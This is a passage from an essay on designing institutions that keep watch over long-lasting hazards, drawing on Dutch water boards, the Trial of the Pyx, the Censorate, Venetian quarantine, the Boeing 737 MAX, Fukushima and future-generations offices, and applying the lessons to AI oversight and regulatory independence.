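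AI is a less favorable case than waste. A copied model does not decay, and it gets easier to run as computing gets cheaper. Its safeguards must withstand people who deliberately look for ways around them, not just natural processes like groundwater flow. Developers also keep making new systems, and a safeguard built into one model does not protect against the next developer's model.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that AI safety is a never-ending institutional task. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolize AI or it will spread. Casper thinks a monopoly is unlikely, noting that no country used nuclear weapons to dominate the world in the 1940s. Once AI spreads, he argues, some leading developers will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious, and an aligned system serves whoever operates it. Alignment would therefore be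 enough only if operators were reliably responsible and the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe.

Nuclear technology is Casper's main example. Engineers have largely succeeded in making power plants and weapons do what their users want, yet the danger of nuclear war remains because its causes are institutional. Better alignment could even increase the danger from AI by speeding up development and making misuse more effective. Casper would prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparedness.

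One critic replied that institutions are necessary but not enough. If nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe, knowledge of how to build them will still spread, and using it will be profitable until something goes badly wrong. The critic compared this with laboratories that study dangerous viruses under inadequate precautions, where better containment needs to be enforced but is still worth inventing. Unless superintelligence is never built, people will need both adequate safety methods and a way to make everyone use them, and the critic thinks both are very hard.

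Casper thinks alignment research gets too much of the effort, especially at the leading companies, though he does not oppose it. He bases this on a judgment that existing alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough. The critic strongly disagrees and expects future systems to be much harder to align than those of 2025. Their dispute depends mainly on this question. If Casper is right, most of the remaining risk lies in who uses AI and how, and institutions should get most of the new effort. If the critic is right, the nuclear comparison fails, because reactor inspectors enforce standards that engineers know how to meet. An AI inspector might be enforcing a standard that nobody can meet, and could then protect the public only by stopping the work.

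A different critic rejected the word "never-ending". This critic expected the critical period to last a few decades at most, because systems much smarter than people could solve most coordination problems. After that, AI systems or enhanced humans would take over much of the work. Casper objected that such reasoning assumes ordinary institutions will or should lose control, and that people can use it to justify harmful acts. The critic denied wanting that outcome. A charter written for 200 years wastes some effort if the critical period is short, but an institution built for 30 years leaves people unprotected for the rest of a longer one. The possibility of a short critical period is still a good reason to put the most effort into the first work generation.

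### A rule for deciding

The designer should first ask how long the danger would last if nobody acted on it. If it would fade within about a century, active control can reasonably provide most of the protection, though the institution still has to plan for lapses. If it would last longer, the designer should estimate the safeguard's *grace period*, meaning how long it would keep protecting people unattended, and compare that with the longest lapse the institution is likely to suffer. New York's tuberculosis program lapsed for more than a decade, which a safeguard with a grace period of fifty years would have outlasted, but not one with a grace period of a week. When the grace period is comfortably longer than any plausible lapse, an ordinary, fallible institution is good enough, provided it eventually recovers or the safeguard outlasts the hazard.

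When the grace period is too short, money should usually go toward lengthening it before hiring extra guards, for example by moving spent fuel from pools to dry casks once it has cooled enough. If nobody can lengthen the grace period but society could recover from a failure, the hazard needs permanent oversight that can quickly find and end its own lapses. If a failure would be irreversible, no known institution is reliable enough, so the hazard should not exist, or should exist only on a scale where society could survive a failure.

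| Hazard | What still protects people during a lapse | What overseers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Waste that decays within a century | Its cover and packaging, and steady decay | Guard the site until the danger has faded |
| Plutonium waste in a closed deep repository | Rock or salt, and engineered barriers | Check the work before closure, then discourage drilling |
| Spent fuel in dry casks | The casks, for decades | Inspect and repackage, and get a repository built |
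| Operating reactors | Automatic shutdown and a limited reserve of cooling | Inspect for as long as reactors run |
| An AI model that its developer keeps on its own servers | Whatever safe behavior training has made reliable | Test it, protect it from theft, and be able to withdraw it |
| An AI model that anyone can download | The same, until someone retrains it, plus defenses elsewhere, such as secure software | Decide before release, then strengthen those defenses |
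| AI systems that nobody has built yet | Very little | Watch development for as long as it continues |

Releasing an AI model for download is like sealing a repository with no way to retrieve its contents. Overseers can insist on evidence beforehand but cannot call back the copies afterwards, which argues for concentrating scrutiny before release. Scrutiny of one model does not cover the next, however, so the case in the last row of the table is the one that needs a permanent institution. Better alignment methods would make the institution's work easier, but someone would still have to check that each new developer uses them.

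## What the oldest inspection and protection bodies do

Designers of permanent oversight can study bodies that lasted for centuries. The Dutch water boards look after dikes and drainage. In the Trial of the Pyx, a jury tests a sample of Britain's new coins. The Chinese Censorate investigated officials on the emperor's behalf, and Venice's health office ran quarantine against plague. Each lasted far longer than seven work generations, but none gave reliable protection throughout.

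### How the water boards inspected dikes

Much of the Netherlands would flood regularly without dikes and pumps. About a thousand years ago, farmers whose land bordered a planned dike began agreeing to build and maintain it. *Sustainability of Dutch Water Boards* (Dolfing and Snellen, 1999) dates the first special bodies for this work, the water boards, to around 1100. *De teloorgang van het poldermodel* (Soens, 2023) finds written proof of fully formed boards only from the thirteenth century.

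At first, each farmer or village had to maintain a particular stretch of dike. *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving* (van Tielhof, 2023) reproduces a 1789 drawing of the numbered posts that marked these stretches along the river Waal.

The chairman of the board and his assistants inspected the works three times a year, on dates they announced beforehand. Around the end of March, they listed the repairs needed after the winter. In June or July, they warned anyone who hadn't started. At the end of October, before the winter storms, they checked the repairs. If a farmer still had not done his share, the inspectors moved into the nearest inn and ate and drank at his expense until he had.

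This was a good way to handle a danger that seldom strikes. A farmer might neglect his stretch for decades without consequence, but he had to pay the inn bill that same week. The boards also couldn't cut off members who didn't contribute, as irrigation associations can. Nobody can withhold flood protection from one farm in the middle of a polder, an area of low land enclosed by dikes. Expelling the farmer would only have left his stretch with no one to maintain it.

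For most offenses, the board gave a warning or a token fine for the first breach and doubled or tripled the fine for later ones. Ordinary fines ran from ten to fifty cents. Digging peat without a permit carried a fine of twenty guilders, at least forty times as much. People burned peat as fuel, and from about 1530 they dredged it from below the waterline, which turned fields into lakes. Strong winds then drove waves across the lakes and against the dikes.

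Despite the heavy fine, the board of Rijnland, in the west of the country, at first granted every permit anyone asked for. In the mid-seventeenth century it restricted digging near the lakes, then exempted residents because their soil was poor. Within a few decades the governors had to admit that the restrictions had failed.

Routine inspection had a similar weakness. As the works multiplied, the boards relied on village officials for extra rounds. Although these officials lived behind the dikes themselves and the boards offered them a third of the fines, Dolfing and Snellen found the same offenses recurring year after year. The village paid the officials, and they sympathized with their neighbors more than with the board. This was an early form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Residents could complain about inspectors, but this did not make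 lax ones stricter. In the eighteenth century, the board of Delfland decided to fine the local official as well as the miller when a mill pumped too much water into the shared canals.

Some overseers also took bribes to ignore neglected maintenance, according to the Watersnoodmuseum's *The Netherlands Waterland*. Andries Vierlingh, a sixteenth-century dike master, complained that his well-connected colleagues knew as much about dikes as "a pig knows about eating with a spoon."

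Landholders sometimes asked for stricter checks. In Delfland they wanted more inspections for duckweed, which clogged the drains. The governors had been checking one ditch in every five or ten, and they agreed to check more. Landholders were probably keener on checking ditches than dikes because a clogged ditch causes trouble in any wet season, while a weak dike may cause none for a lifetime.

### Who paid and who had a say

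Over the centuries, most boards replaced work in kind with a land tax and hired people to maintain the dikes. In coastal Flanders this happened around 1270 to 1280, but in some regions the old duties lasted into the nineteenth century. The boards' guiding principle was that everyone who benefited had to pay and that paying gave them a say.

In practice, fewer people had a say over time. Soens describes contested elections for board members in fifteenth-century Holland, with named candidates and debate. Van Tielhof recounts that many boards later moved their meetings from the sluice or the parish church to the town hall, and that new rules kept small owners out. On the regional boards, large landowners chose their own colleagues without elections (Havekes and van Dam, 2022, *Dutch Regional Water Authorities*). After repeated floods and tax increases in the sixteenth century, residents accused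 the governors of incompetence. Outside authorities responded by giving the principal landowners, who were the larger taxpayers, power to approve budgets and large works.

The boards often failed. Soens reports that Zeeland Flanders alone lost 45 parishes to the water between the late thirteenth and late sixteenth centuries. Van Cruyningen writes in *From disaster to sustainability* (2014) that insufficient maintenance was the main cause of the floods that covered much of the southwest in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

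Historians still disagree about why the Christmas flood of 1717 killed more than 2,000 people in the province of Groningen. Van Tielhof blames outdated rules that required farmers in the coastal villages to maintain the sea dikes with their own labor, although those dikes by then protected much of the province. Soens blames landowners who had enclosed the salt marshes, which used to act as a buffer against storms. Van Tielhof replies that the landowners had built only low summer dikes there before the floods of 1686 and 1717. If she is right, a board could enforce all its rules and still fail to protect the land, because the land had changed since the rules were written.

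Floods did not reliably lead to reform, either. *Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards* (Van Bavel, Curtis and Soens, 2018) found that communities tended to adapt their institutions only when a hazard directly harmed the interests of the rich and powerful.

### The flood of 1953

On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm surge broke dikes across the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Officials at the water ministry had known since about 1940 that the region's dikes were too low. According to Havekes and van Dam, they had written several reports proposing improvements but got no political support. Since before the Second World War, the coastal boards had lacked the money to strengthen their dikes.

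Zeeland alone had more than 300 boards, many of them founded when dikes were small. Since then the land had sunk, and reclamation had narrowed the sea inlets, which made the water rise higher. The dikes had to grow, but the area that paid for them often stayed the same. In many places, only the polders on the seafront paid for the sea dike, even though it also protected those further inland. Owners whose land was worth more because its taxes were low resisted plans to spread the cost.

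Dividing the dikes among so many boards also made a weak point more likely. If thirty boards share the ring of dikes around an island, and each independently has a 98 percent chance of having its stretch in order, the whole ring has only a 55 percent chance of being sound.

Many dikes managed by the national government also broke, so small boards were not the whole problem. The warning system failed too. The national broadcaster went off the air on Saturday night to observe the Sunday rest. Telegrams and calls from the storm warning service did not reach local officials, who had not connected to the system or were out celebrating. Residents were used to storm surges and found it hard to tell which would be dangerous.

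After the flood, the national government built the Delta Works, a series of huge dams across the sea inlets, and the neglected reports helped it move quickly. Mergers cut the number of water boards from 2,647 in 1950 to 21 in 2022, and Zeeland now has one. The boards also gained their own bank, which lends to them cheaply, and the power to tax all residents instead of mainly farmers. They now collect about €3.2 billion a year, which they may spend only on water management.

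Voters directly elect most members of each governing board, and interest groups hold the remaining seats, according to Kiesraad's *Elections of the Water authority*. About half the electorate voted in 2019. The next elections are on March 17, 2027, according to *Why elections?* by HHNK, one of the boards.

A larger board can afford engineers and big repairs, but if it lapses, it exposes a whole province to flooding. Outside supervision therefore matters more than it did when each board guarded a few farms. The Dutch provinces and national government now set the standards for dikes and can overrule the boards.

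Public alarm did not last long. In 1974, 21 years or about one work generation after the flood, a government committee reviewed the boards and concluded that they were still the best bodies for regional water management. Dolfing and Snellen remark that the flood had by then more or less faded from the nation's memory.

Dutch law now requires the managers of the main flood defenses to assess them every twelve years. The latest national assessment, completed in 2023, found that roughly 2,000 kilometers of dikes, more than half of the main system, would need strengthening by 2050. The government had introduced new and often stricter standards in 2017, so the shortfall does not mean that the boards had let the dikes decay. Finding it before a storm did is a good sign, but officials had also found the weak dikes before the 1953 flood. Whether the boards finish the work on time is a better test.

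### The Trial of the Pyx

The Trial of the Pyx, a test of sample coins named after the box that holds them, was first held in 1248. The value of a silver penny then depended heavily on its metal, so a dishonest mint could profit by making coins too light or adding cheaper metal. The Goldsmiths' Company, London's guild for the precious-metal trades, provides the jury, but it is uncertain when it began doing so. The company's *Chancellor receives positive Verdict at Mansion House* (2026) gives 1327, while *Verdict of the Trail of the Pyx*, from its own laboratory, the London Assay Office, gives 1580. Trials were irregular for centuries and have been annual since 1871.

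The Royal Mint puts coins from every batch it strikes into sealed boxes. In February the jurors count and weigh them in packets of 50, and keep one coin from each packet for detailed analysis, according to Jewellery Monthly. The guild's laboratory, which also earns fees by testing jewelry, spends about three months checking the coins' size, weight and composition. A senior judge then announces the verdict. The Mint submitted 7,838 coins for the trial that it passed in May 2026. The finance minister, who is also Master of the Mint, is responsible for the result.

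This arrangement separates the people who make the coins from those who test them, and historically it gave the testers a reason to be strict. The testers were goldsmiths, who took coins in payment and melted them down, so light coins cost them money.

For centuries, though, the test was far too lenient. The rules allowed an error in weight that grew in proportion to the number of coins, but as the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed out in 1977, random errors mostly cancel out when many coins are weighed together. Suppose the weights of individual coins vary with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the allowance is 3 percent. If a mint master makes coins 2.5 percent too light on average, a single coin has a 31 percent chance of failing, while fifty coins weighed together have about a 0.02 percent chance. To give an honest mint master the same chance of failing with fifty coins as with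 one, the jury should have allowed an average error of only 3/√50, or about 0.4 percent. It would then almost always have caught the fraud.

A jury could also test coins only against the standard the government had set. Between 1544 and 1551, the governments of Henry VIII and Edward VI cut the silver content of English coins from more than 90 percent to as little as 25 percent. People who accepted a debased coin could be cheated even if it met the official standard exactly.

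The metal in ordinary British coins no longer determines what they can buy, so their trial is mostly ceremony and quality control. The trial still matters to people who buy gold, silver and platinum coins for their metal.

### The Censorate

Chinese emperors had officials called censors from the third century BC, and later dynasties kept some version of the office until imperial rule ended in 1912. Censors investigated other officials and could accuse them before the emperor. They could also criticize the emperor's own conduct.

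Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), the Censorate had about 110 investigating censors. Some toured a province for a year at a time, checking accounts, granaries and prisons and hearing complaints. The Censorate also helped evaluate provincial officials every three years and those in the capital every six. Investigating censors held a low rank, so they had less to lose than a minister, yet they could report directly to the emperor. The state paid them. Senior censors reviewed their work, and censors could accuse one another.

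The emperor had good reason to want honest reports about distant officials, who might steal his taxes or provoke a revolt. He often had less reason to want them about himself or his favorites, and he appointed, promoted and punished the censors. When censors opposed the reforms of the chief minister Wang Anshi around 1070, the court removed many of them and appointed Wang's supporters. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior censor, accused the powerful eunuch Wei Zhongxian of 24 crimes. Wei had Yang arrested, and Yang died in prison in 1625. Wei's allies, some of them censors, then used accusations to purge his enemies.

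The Censorate kept its staff and powers throughout such episodes. It probably survived partly because rulers could use it to watch their subordinates and attack their opponents, but this usefulness also made the censors least reliable when the danger came from the top.

### Venice's health office

Venice opened a permanent plague hospital on an island in 1423 and later set aside a second island for people and goods that might be infected. In the 1480s it created a permanent health office under three noblemen, whom the government replaced regularly. Officials inspected arriving ships and travelers' papers, held suspect crews and cargoes, often for about forty days, and investigated suspicious deaths in the city. Public money, much of it from the state's salt monopoly, supported the hospitals, and merchants bore much of the cost of delay.

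The office's hardest decision was when to declare an outbreak. Declaring plague stopped trade at once and hurt the merchant nobility from which the health officers came. In 1576, during an epidemic that had begun the year before, two eminent professors from Padua assured the government that the disease was not true plague. The authorities relaxed their precautions, and deaths rose sharply. The epidemic killed about 50,000 people, more than a quarter of the population. Another in 1630 and 1631 killed about a third. By the usual account, a carpenter caught the disease while working on an island where an ambassador's party was in quarantine, then carried it back to the city.

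Health offices in other Italian cities provided an independent check on Venice. They exchanged news of disease and suspended trade with places they distrusted. An official in another port had strong reason to find out whether Venice was hiding an outbreak, and much less reason to protect Venetian merchants.

After the plague epidemic that ended in 1631, Venice had no comparable outbreak before the republic fell in 1797. But plague also disappeared from most of western Europe during that time, so it's hard to say how much credit the health office deserves.

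### Do inspectors with a stake do better?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share resources such as pastures and irrigation water without exhausting them. She found no specific rules that the most durable arrangements had in common, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight broader principles. These arrangements have clear boundaries, match what members contribute to what they receive, and let most of the people affected help change the rules. Inspectors are members of the community or answer to it. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offenses, and members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities accept the community's right to organize, and larger systems contain smaller groups that manage local tasks.

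The water boards followed most of these principles, at least in part, and still lapsed repeatedly, while the Censorate lasted for some two thousand years despite following few of them. Following the principles therefore doesn't guarantee vigilance, and an institution can survive without most of them.

This does not refute Ostrom, who was explaining how communities keep a shared resource productive and get members to follow the rules. Van Tielhof argues that the theory fits dikes poorly. Farmers who share irrigation water compete for it, but protecting one house behind a dike does not reduce the protection of the next. The main problem with dikes is free riding, where people benefit without paying their share.

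Dolfing and Snellen tested Ostrom's principles on the water boards, and two of her expectations failed. Inspectors who answered to the users were often lax, though she had expected them to be cheap and effective. Governors repeatedly complained that fines were too low to stop offenders, though she had expected low fines to be enough.

Part of the explanation is that inspectors can have a stake in being lenient as well as in being strict:

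| Inspectors | What they could lose if they were lax | What they could lose if they were strict |
|---|---|---|
| Village officials checking dikes | Their own homes, in some future storm | Their neighbors' goodwill, at once |
| Goldsmiths testing coins | Money, whenever they accepted light coins | Favor with the Crown |
| Censors investigating the emperor's favorites | Usually little | Their careers, and sometimes their lives |
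| Venetian health officers | Their own families' safety | Trade that their own class depended on |
| Health officers in other ports | Their own city's safety | Some trade with Venice |

The village officials had the stake that Ostrom's principle requires, but the benefit of strictness was distant and shared, while the burden fell on them personally and at once. Goldsmiths and foreign health officers were better placed because they would suffer from a failure and depended little on the goodwill of the people they checked. A designer should therefore look for inspectors in that position, or put them in it by penalizing lax inspection promptly, as Delfland tried to do.

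### Features that only help an institution survive

Some features of these bodies plausibly made them more vigilant. The Dutch inspection calendar left time for repairs before the winter storms, and the inn bill made neglect immediately expensive. Goldsmiths tested the metal itself instead of relying on the Mint's paperwork. Taxpayers who had to approve a board's budget could question its work every year.

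Other features kept a body alive without improving its work, and a few probably made the work worse. When the French-backed revolution of 1795 dissolved other public bodies, the water boards stayed because the new rulers thought water management too important to leave unattended. Reformers then tried to write a national water law and gave up, probably because the existing arrangements were too complex. The constitution of 1848 called for a law on the boards, but the government found it impractical to write one for hundreds of boards with such different rules. This complexity helped protect the boards from reform for more than a century, including the tiny, underfunded ones that failed in 1953.

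Prestige can have a similar effect. People scrutinize respected public institutions less and forgive their failures for longer, according to *Guardians of Public Value* (Boin, Fahy and 't Hart, 2020). That protects an institution after an honest mistake, but it can also hide a lapse. Van Tielhof notes that some water boards began commissioning ornate silver drinking cups after about 1600, while a small elite was taking control of the boards. Ceremony is more useful when it forces people to do the actual work, as the Trial of the Pyx does by requiring a laboratory test before the verdict.

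An independent tax protects a water board from cuts by a distant finance ministry and pays for repairs. But it sustains vigilance only if the taxed area grows along with the danger, which did not happen in Zeeland before 1953.

### Why four long-lived cases prove little

These four bodies are well known largely because they lasted, so choosing them as examples introduces the same survivorship bias as lists of old companies. Many short-lived inspectorates may also have had fixed calendars, independent testers and their own taxes.

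The surviving records can also be misleading. A long list of fines might mean that dikes were in poor condition, or that inspectors were unusually alert. Boards that collapsed after a flood probably left fewer records than those that carried on.

Comparisons between similar bodies are better evidence than the age of any single board, and the history of dikes offers some. Rulers in the German principalities often imposed centralized, tax-funded maintenance, and several of these reforms failed and had to be undone. Dutch authorities were too weak to impose such changes, so they negotiated and offered subsidies, and the reforms usually lasted. Van Tielhof attributes the difference mainly to local support. However, the regions also differed in their economies and landownership, and a lasting reform does not necessarily produce sound dikes.

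A stronger study would compare the condition of the dikes of every water board that existed in, say, 1700 under different inspection and tax rules, adjusting for how exposed each board was to the sea. Without such a study, a designer can borrow the inn bill or the outside jury as a promising idea, but has no basis for estimating how many years of vigilance it would add.

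## Writing a charter that keeps the institution independent

A founder has the most influence over a safety institution while drafting its charter, the law that sets its purpose, powers and leadership. After that, other people will run or influence it, and some will have reasons to weaken it. The firms it oversees want fewer delays, and ministers want to avoid embarrassment. They can make the institution more lenient or close it, and a clause that guards against one may make the other more likely.

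### Will and capacity

La Porte and Keller list eight conditions for institutional constancy. Four sustain the will to keep a commitment, and four supply the capacity to keep it. The clauses in the right-hand column, which La Porte and Keller did not propose, illustrate how a legislature could support each condition.

| | Condition | A clause that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Will | A formal goal of holding to the spirit of the original agreement | Define the harm to prevent, and leave the methods open |
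| Will | Respected leaders who publicly call on staff to honor it | The head testifies every year on what the institution might miss |
| Will | Norms that carry the commitment from one generation to the next | Protection and promotion for staff who report problems |
| Will | Strong pressure from outside regulators and public watchdogs | A right for outsiders to see the data and to sue over inaction |
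| Capacity | Skilled staff whom the agency rewards for long-term work | A minimum number of qualified inspectors |
| Capacity | Resources for handing on knowledge | Overlap between departing experts and their successors |
| Capacity | Analysis of how today's decisions will affect the future | A published study before any major change of standards |
| Capacity | The ability to detect early signs of failure and correct them | Outside tests, with a deadline for acting on the results |

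A legislature can enact only part of this. It can require the head to testify, but it can't make the staff believe that the testimony matters. The last condition nearly restates the goal, because constancy mostly means finding and correcting failures early.

La Porte and Keller offered an untested framework for analysis. La Porte had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, but researchers can observe them for only a few years, far short of seven work generations. Nobody appears to have compared institutions that met the conditions with similar ones that did not. The list is most useful for finding omissions in a draft charter.

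### How independence erodes

The best-known account of how regulators lose their independence is in a 1955 book on American regulatory commissions by Marver Bernstein, a Princeton political scientist. Bernstein described a life cycle with four stages. During gestation, which may take 20 years or more, reformers campaign against some abuse until the legislature creates a commission. In its youth, the commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces firms with better lawyers. Its supporters think they have won and turn to other causes. In maturity, the commission has few allies, so it avoids fights, follows precedent and starts to treat the industry's health as its own responsibility. In old age, it mostly protects existing arrangements, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

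The economist George Stigler took a bleaker view, arguing in a 1971 article that an industry acquires regulation for itself and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit from the start. The article has become identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

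These accounts call for different charters. If age causes capture, a legislature could close each regulator after 30 years and start again. If the industry shapes its regulator from the beginning, starting again gives the industry another chance to do so.

The evidence supports neither account very well. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight agencies over their whole lives and found that they did not necessarily lose political support, become more captured or grow more rigid as they aged. Weingast (1978) compared several agencies' budgets with what rival theories predicted. His results, which he called tentative, showed that groups other than producers had influence, and they counted against both the life cycle theory and the theory that producers design regulation as a cartel. Eight agencies is a small sample, and much of this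 debate was about prices and licenses, not safety. Still, a founder shouldn't assume that a young regulator is independent or that an old one is captured.

In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein complained that few studies examined what regulators actually do. He also suggested that safety might be a special case, in which the regulator's aims and the firm's tend to coincide: "No firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor." That is true, but a firm can sincerely believe that an unsafe reactor is safe. The regulator's job is to check whether the firm is right, which it can't do if it has adopted the firm's beliefs.

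A regulator can easily adopt the views of the industry it oversees. Its inspectors may come from the industry and hope to return to it. They may rely on a firm's engineers for analysis they can't do themselves. Where fees from firms pay the regulator's salaries, its managers may start to think of those firms as customers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. In each case a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, though the aircraft had two.

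The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design in March 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking for the agency. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents dealing with MCAS, then delegated those too. Its Boeing office had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing staff who acted for the agency, or more than 60 per engineer.

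There are reasonable arguments for delegation. A regulator can't easily match a manufacturer's knowledge of its own aircraft, and aviation authorities worldwide delegate some of this work. The FAA had done so for more than 50 years, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Regulators can also miss problems when they do the work themselves. When FAA staff reviewed Boeing's safety assessment of the battery in an earlier aircraft, the 787, they didn't notice that it left out the worst effects of a fire.

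The FAA used to appoint each person who did the delegated work, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. But under a program the agency created in 2005, Boeing chose these people, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The change was partly meant to spare those specialists a large number of inquiries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of these employees reported undue pressure. Some raised problems with the MAX inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required it.

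Penalties were also too small to matter. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases with an initial payment of $12 million, about 0.015 percent of its gross profits over the period when most of the violations occurred.

On October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to "delegate fully" to approved manufacturers unless it found a safety reason not to. Congress reversed itself in December 2020 with an act that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, repealed two provisions encouraging delegation. The act also made it illegal to interfere with the manufacturers' employees who do the delegated work. Supervisors who do so now face personal fines, under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*. The FAA must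 also approve anyone a manufacturer has selected for this work since January 2022, under the Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. These clauses address the right problem, which is who picks the checkers and who can pressure them, but Boeing still pays its checkers' salaries.

The FAA has since returned a different task to Boeing, which is certifying that each finished aircraft is safe to fly before an airline takes delivery. The FAA took this job away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began doing it in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA handed it back after finding that the two reached similar results, as Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Comparing results this way is a sensible test of a delegate, although Boeing's inspectors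 presumably knew about the comparison.

By October the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was calling for faster approval of aircraft, citing long waits and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). Less than eight years after the second crash, well within one work generation, the FAA was again under pressure to hurry, though Duffy may be right that approvals take too long.

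*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in AI oversight, where people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems mainly by building them. It recommends evaluators who don't need a developer's permission or money, and investigators modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines US crashes independently of the FAA and publishes what it finds.

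### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Ministry officials changed posts every two or three years, so an inspector seldom learned enough to challenge a utility's engineers and might have to promote the industry in the next post. Some senior officials retired to jobs at the utilities, a common practice in Japan known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven."

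A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to double-check the agency, but the commission also relied on the industry. In the early 1990s, when it considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power, it asked the utilities to help write the case against it.

In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, but the plant's defenses were designed for about six. TEPCO asked for more research instead of building higher defenses, and did not report the figure to the regulator until March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

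A parliamentary investigation concluded in 2012 that the utilities had captured their regulators. The safety agency was only ten years old, so the old age Bernstein described can't explain its capture. The government had made it dependent from the start.

Later that year Japan opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. Parliament must approve its five commissioners, and the law generally stops its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though the authority is less than one working generation old.

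### When the legislature closes the office

An institution that resists capture may be abolished. Several countries have created offices to speak for future generations, and some were soon abolished.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from the government, comment on bills, and delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and later abolished the post. Members had complained about the cost and the interference in their work.

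Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. Fülöp could investigate complaints, join court cases and press authorities to halt environmental damage. In 2010 the opposition alliance won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution on its own. The new constitution declares a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations, but from 2012 it also merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office, where the representative of future generations is now a deputy with fewer staff and much weaker powers.

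Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and the second commissioner is now in office. The commissioner can't stop public bodies from doing anything, but can review what they do and make recommendations. The bodies must either follow these or publicly explain why not.

The two offices that could obstruct a government lost their independence within about five years, while the one that can only advise still exists. This suggests a trade-off between power and survival, but three cases can't prove it. Hungary's new government was reorganizing many other institutions too, and the Welsh office has existed for only about half a work generation.

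An institution that might need to shut down a reactor needs more than the power to give advice, but its charter can keep its strongest power narrow. The charter might let it halt an activity for 60 days, after which elected officials could overrule it only by publishing their reasons. These officials would have less to gain from abolishing the institution because they could overrule individual decisions, though they may overrule some that are right.

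### Constitutional protection or ordinary law

Legislators can put an institution in the constitution or require more than a simple majority to change its charter. Either step protects it from a hostile government with a narrow majority, but not for centuries. Few constitutions last that long, and a government can win enough seats to override these protections with only a little over half the vote, as Hungary's governing alliance did when it won two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

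Such protection can also make a mistake hard to correct. In 1958 Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives at any dose if they were found to cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the clause came to cover residues that posed a negligible risk. Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996, even though the clause was an ordinary law that a simple majority could change.

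Specific rules go out of date faster than purposes do. If a charter contains 20 technical rules, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of becoming wrong, about 13 will be wrong after 50 years. At 20 percent a year, which may be closer to the pace of AI, half will be wrong in about three years. A founder should therefore entrench the institution's purpose, its power to inspect and the independence of its leaders, and let the institution change its technical standards through ordinary procedures.

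One variation is to let a simple majority strengthen the charter but require two-thirds to weaken it. This makes gradual erosion harder, but it also makes an overly strict rule hard to remove. Lawyers can also dispute which threshold applies, since a change can strengthen one protection and weaken another.

### Permanence or periodic renewal

Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, because the dead have no right to bind the living. A sunset clause similarly ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Officials then have to show regularly that their institution still works, and legislators get a chance to fix it. The National Academies' *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) points out that people managing contaminated land often have to make decisions under uncertainty that no amount of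 study will remove, which is a good reason for repeated review.

Renewal can fail even when nearly everyone supports it. The US government used to inspect about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to make sure terrorists could not exploit them. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the program. One senator then blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspectors' authority expired.

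An institution that needs regular renewal may not last for centuries, even if each renewal is likely to succeed. One that needs renewing every ten years must get through 19 renewals to last 200 years. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of success, the institution has a 38 percent chance of getting through all 19. If each has a 99 percent chance, the overall chance is 83 percent. Each renewal also lets the regulated industry bargain to weaken the institution's powers.

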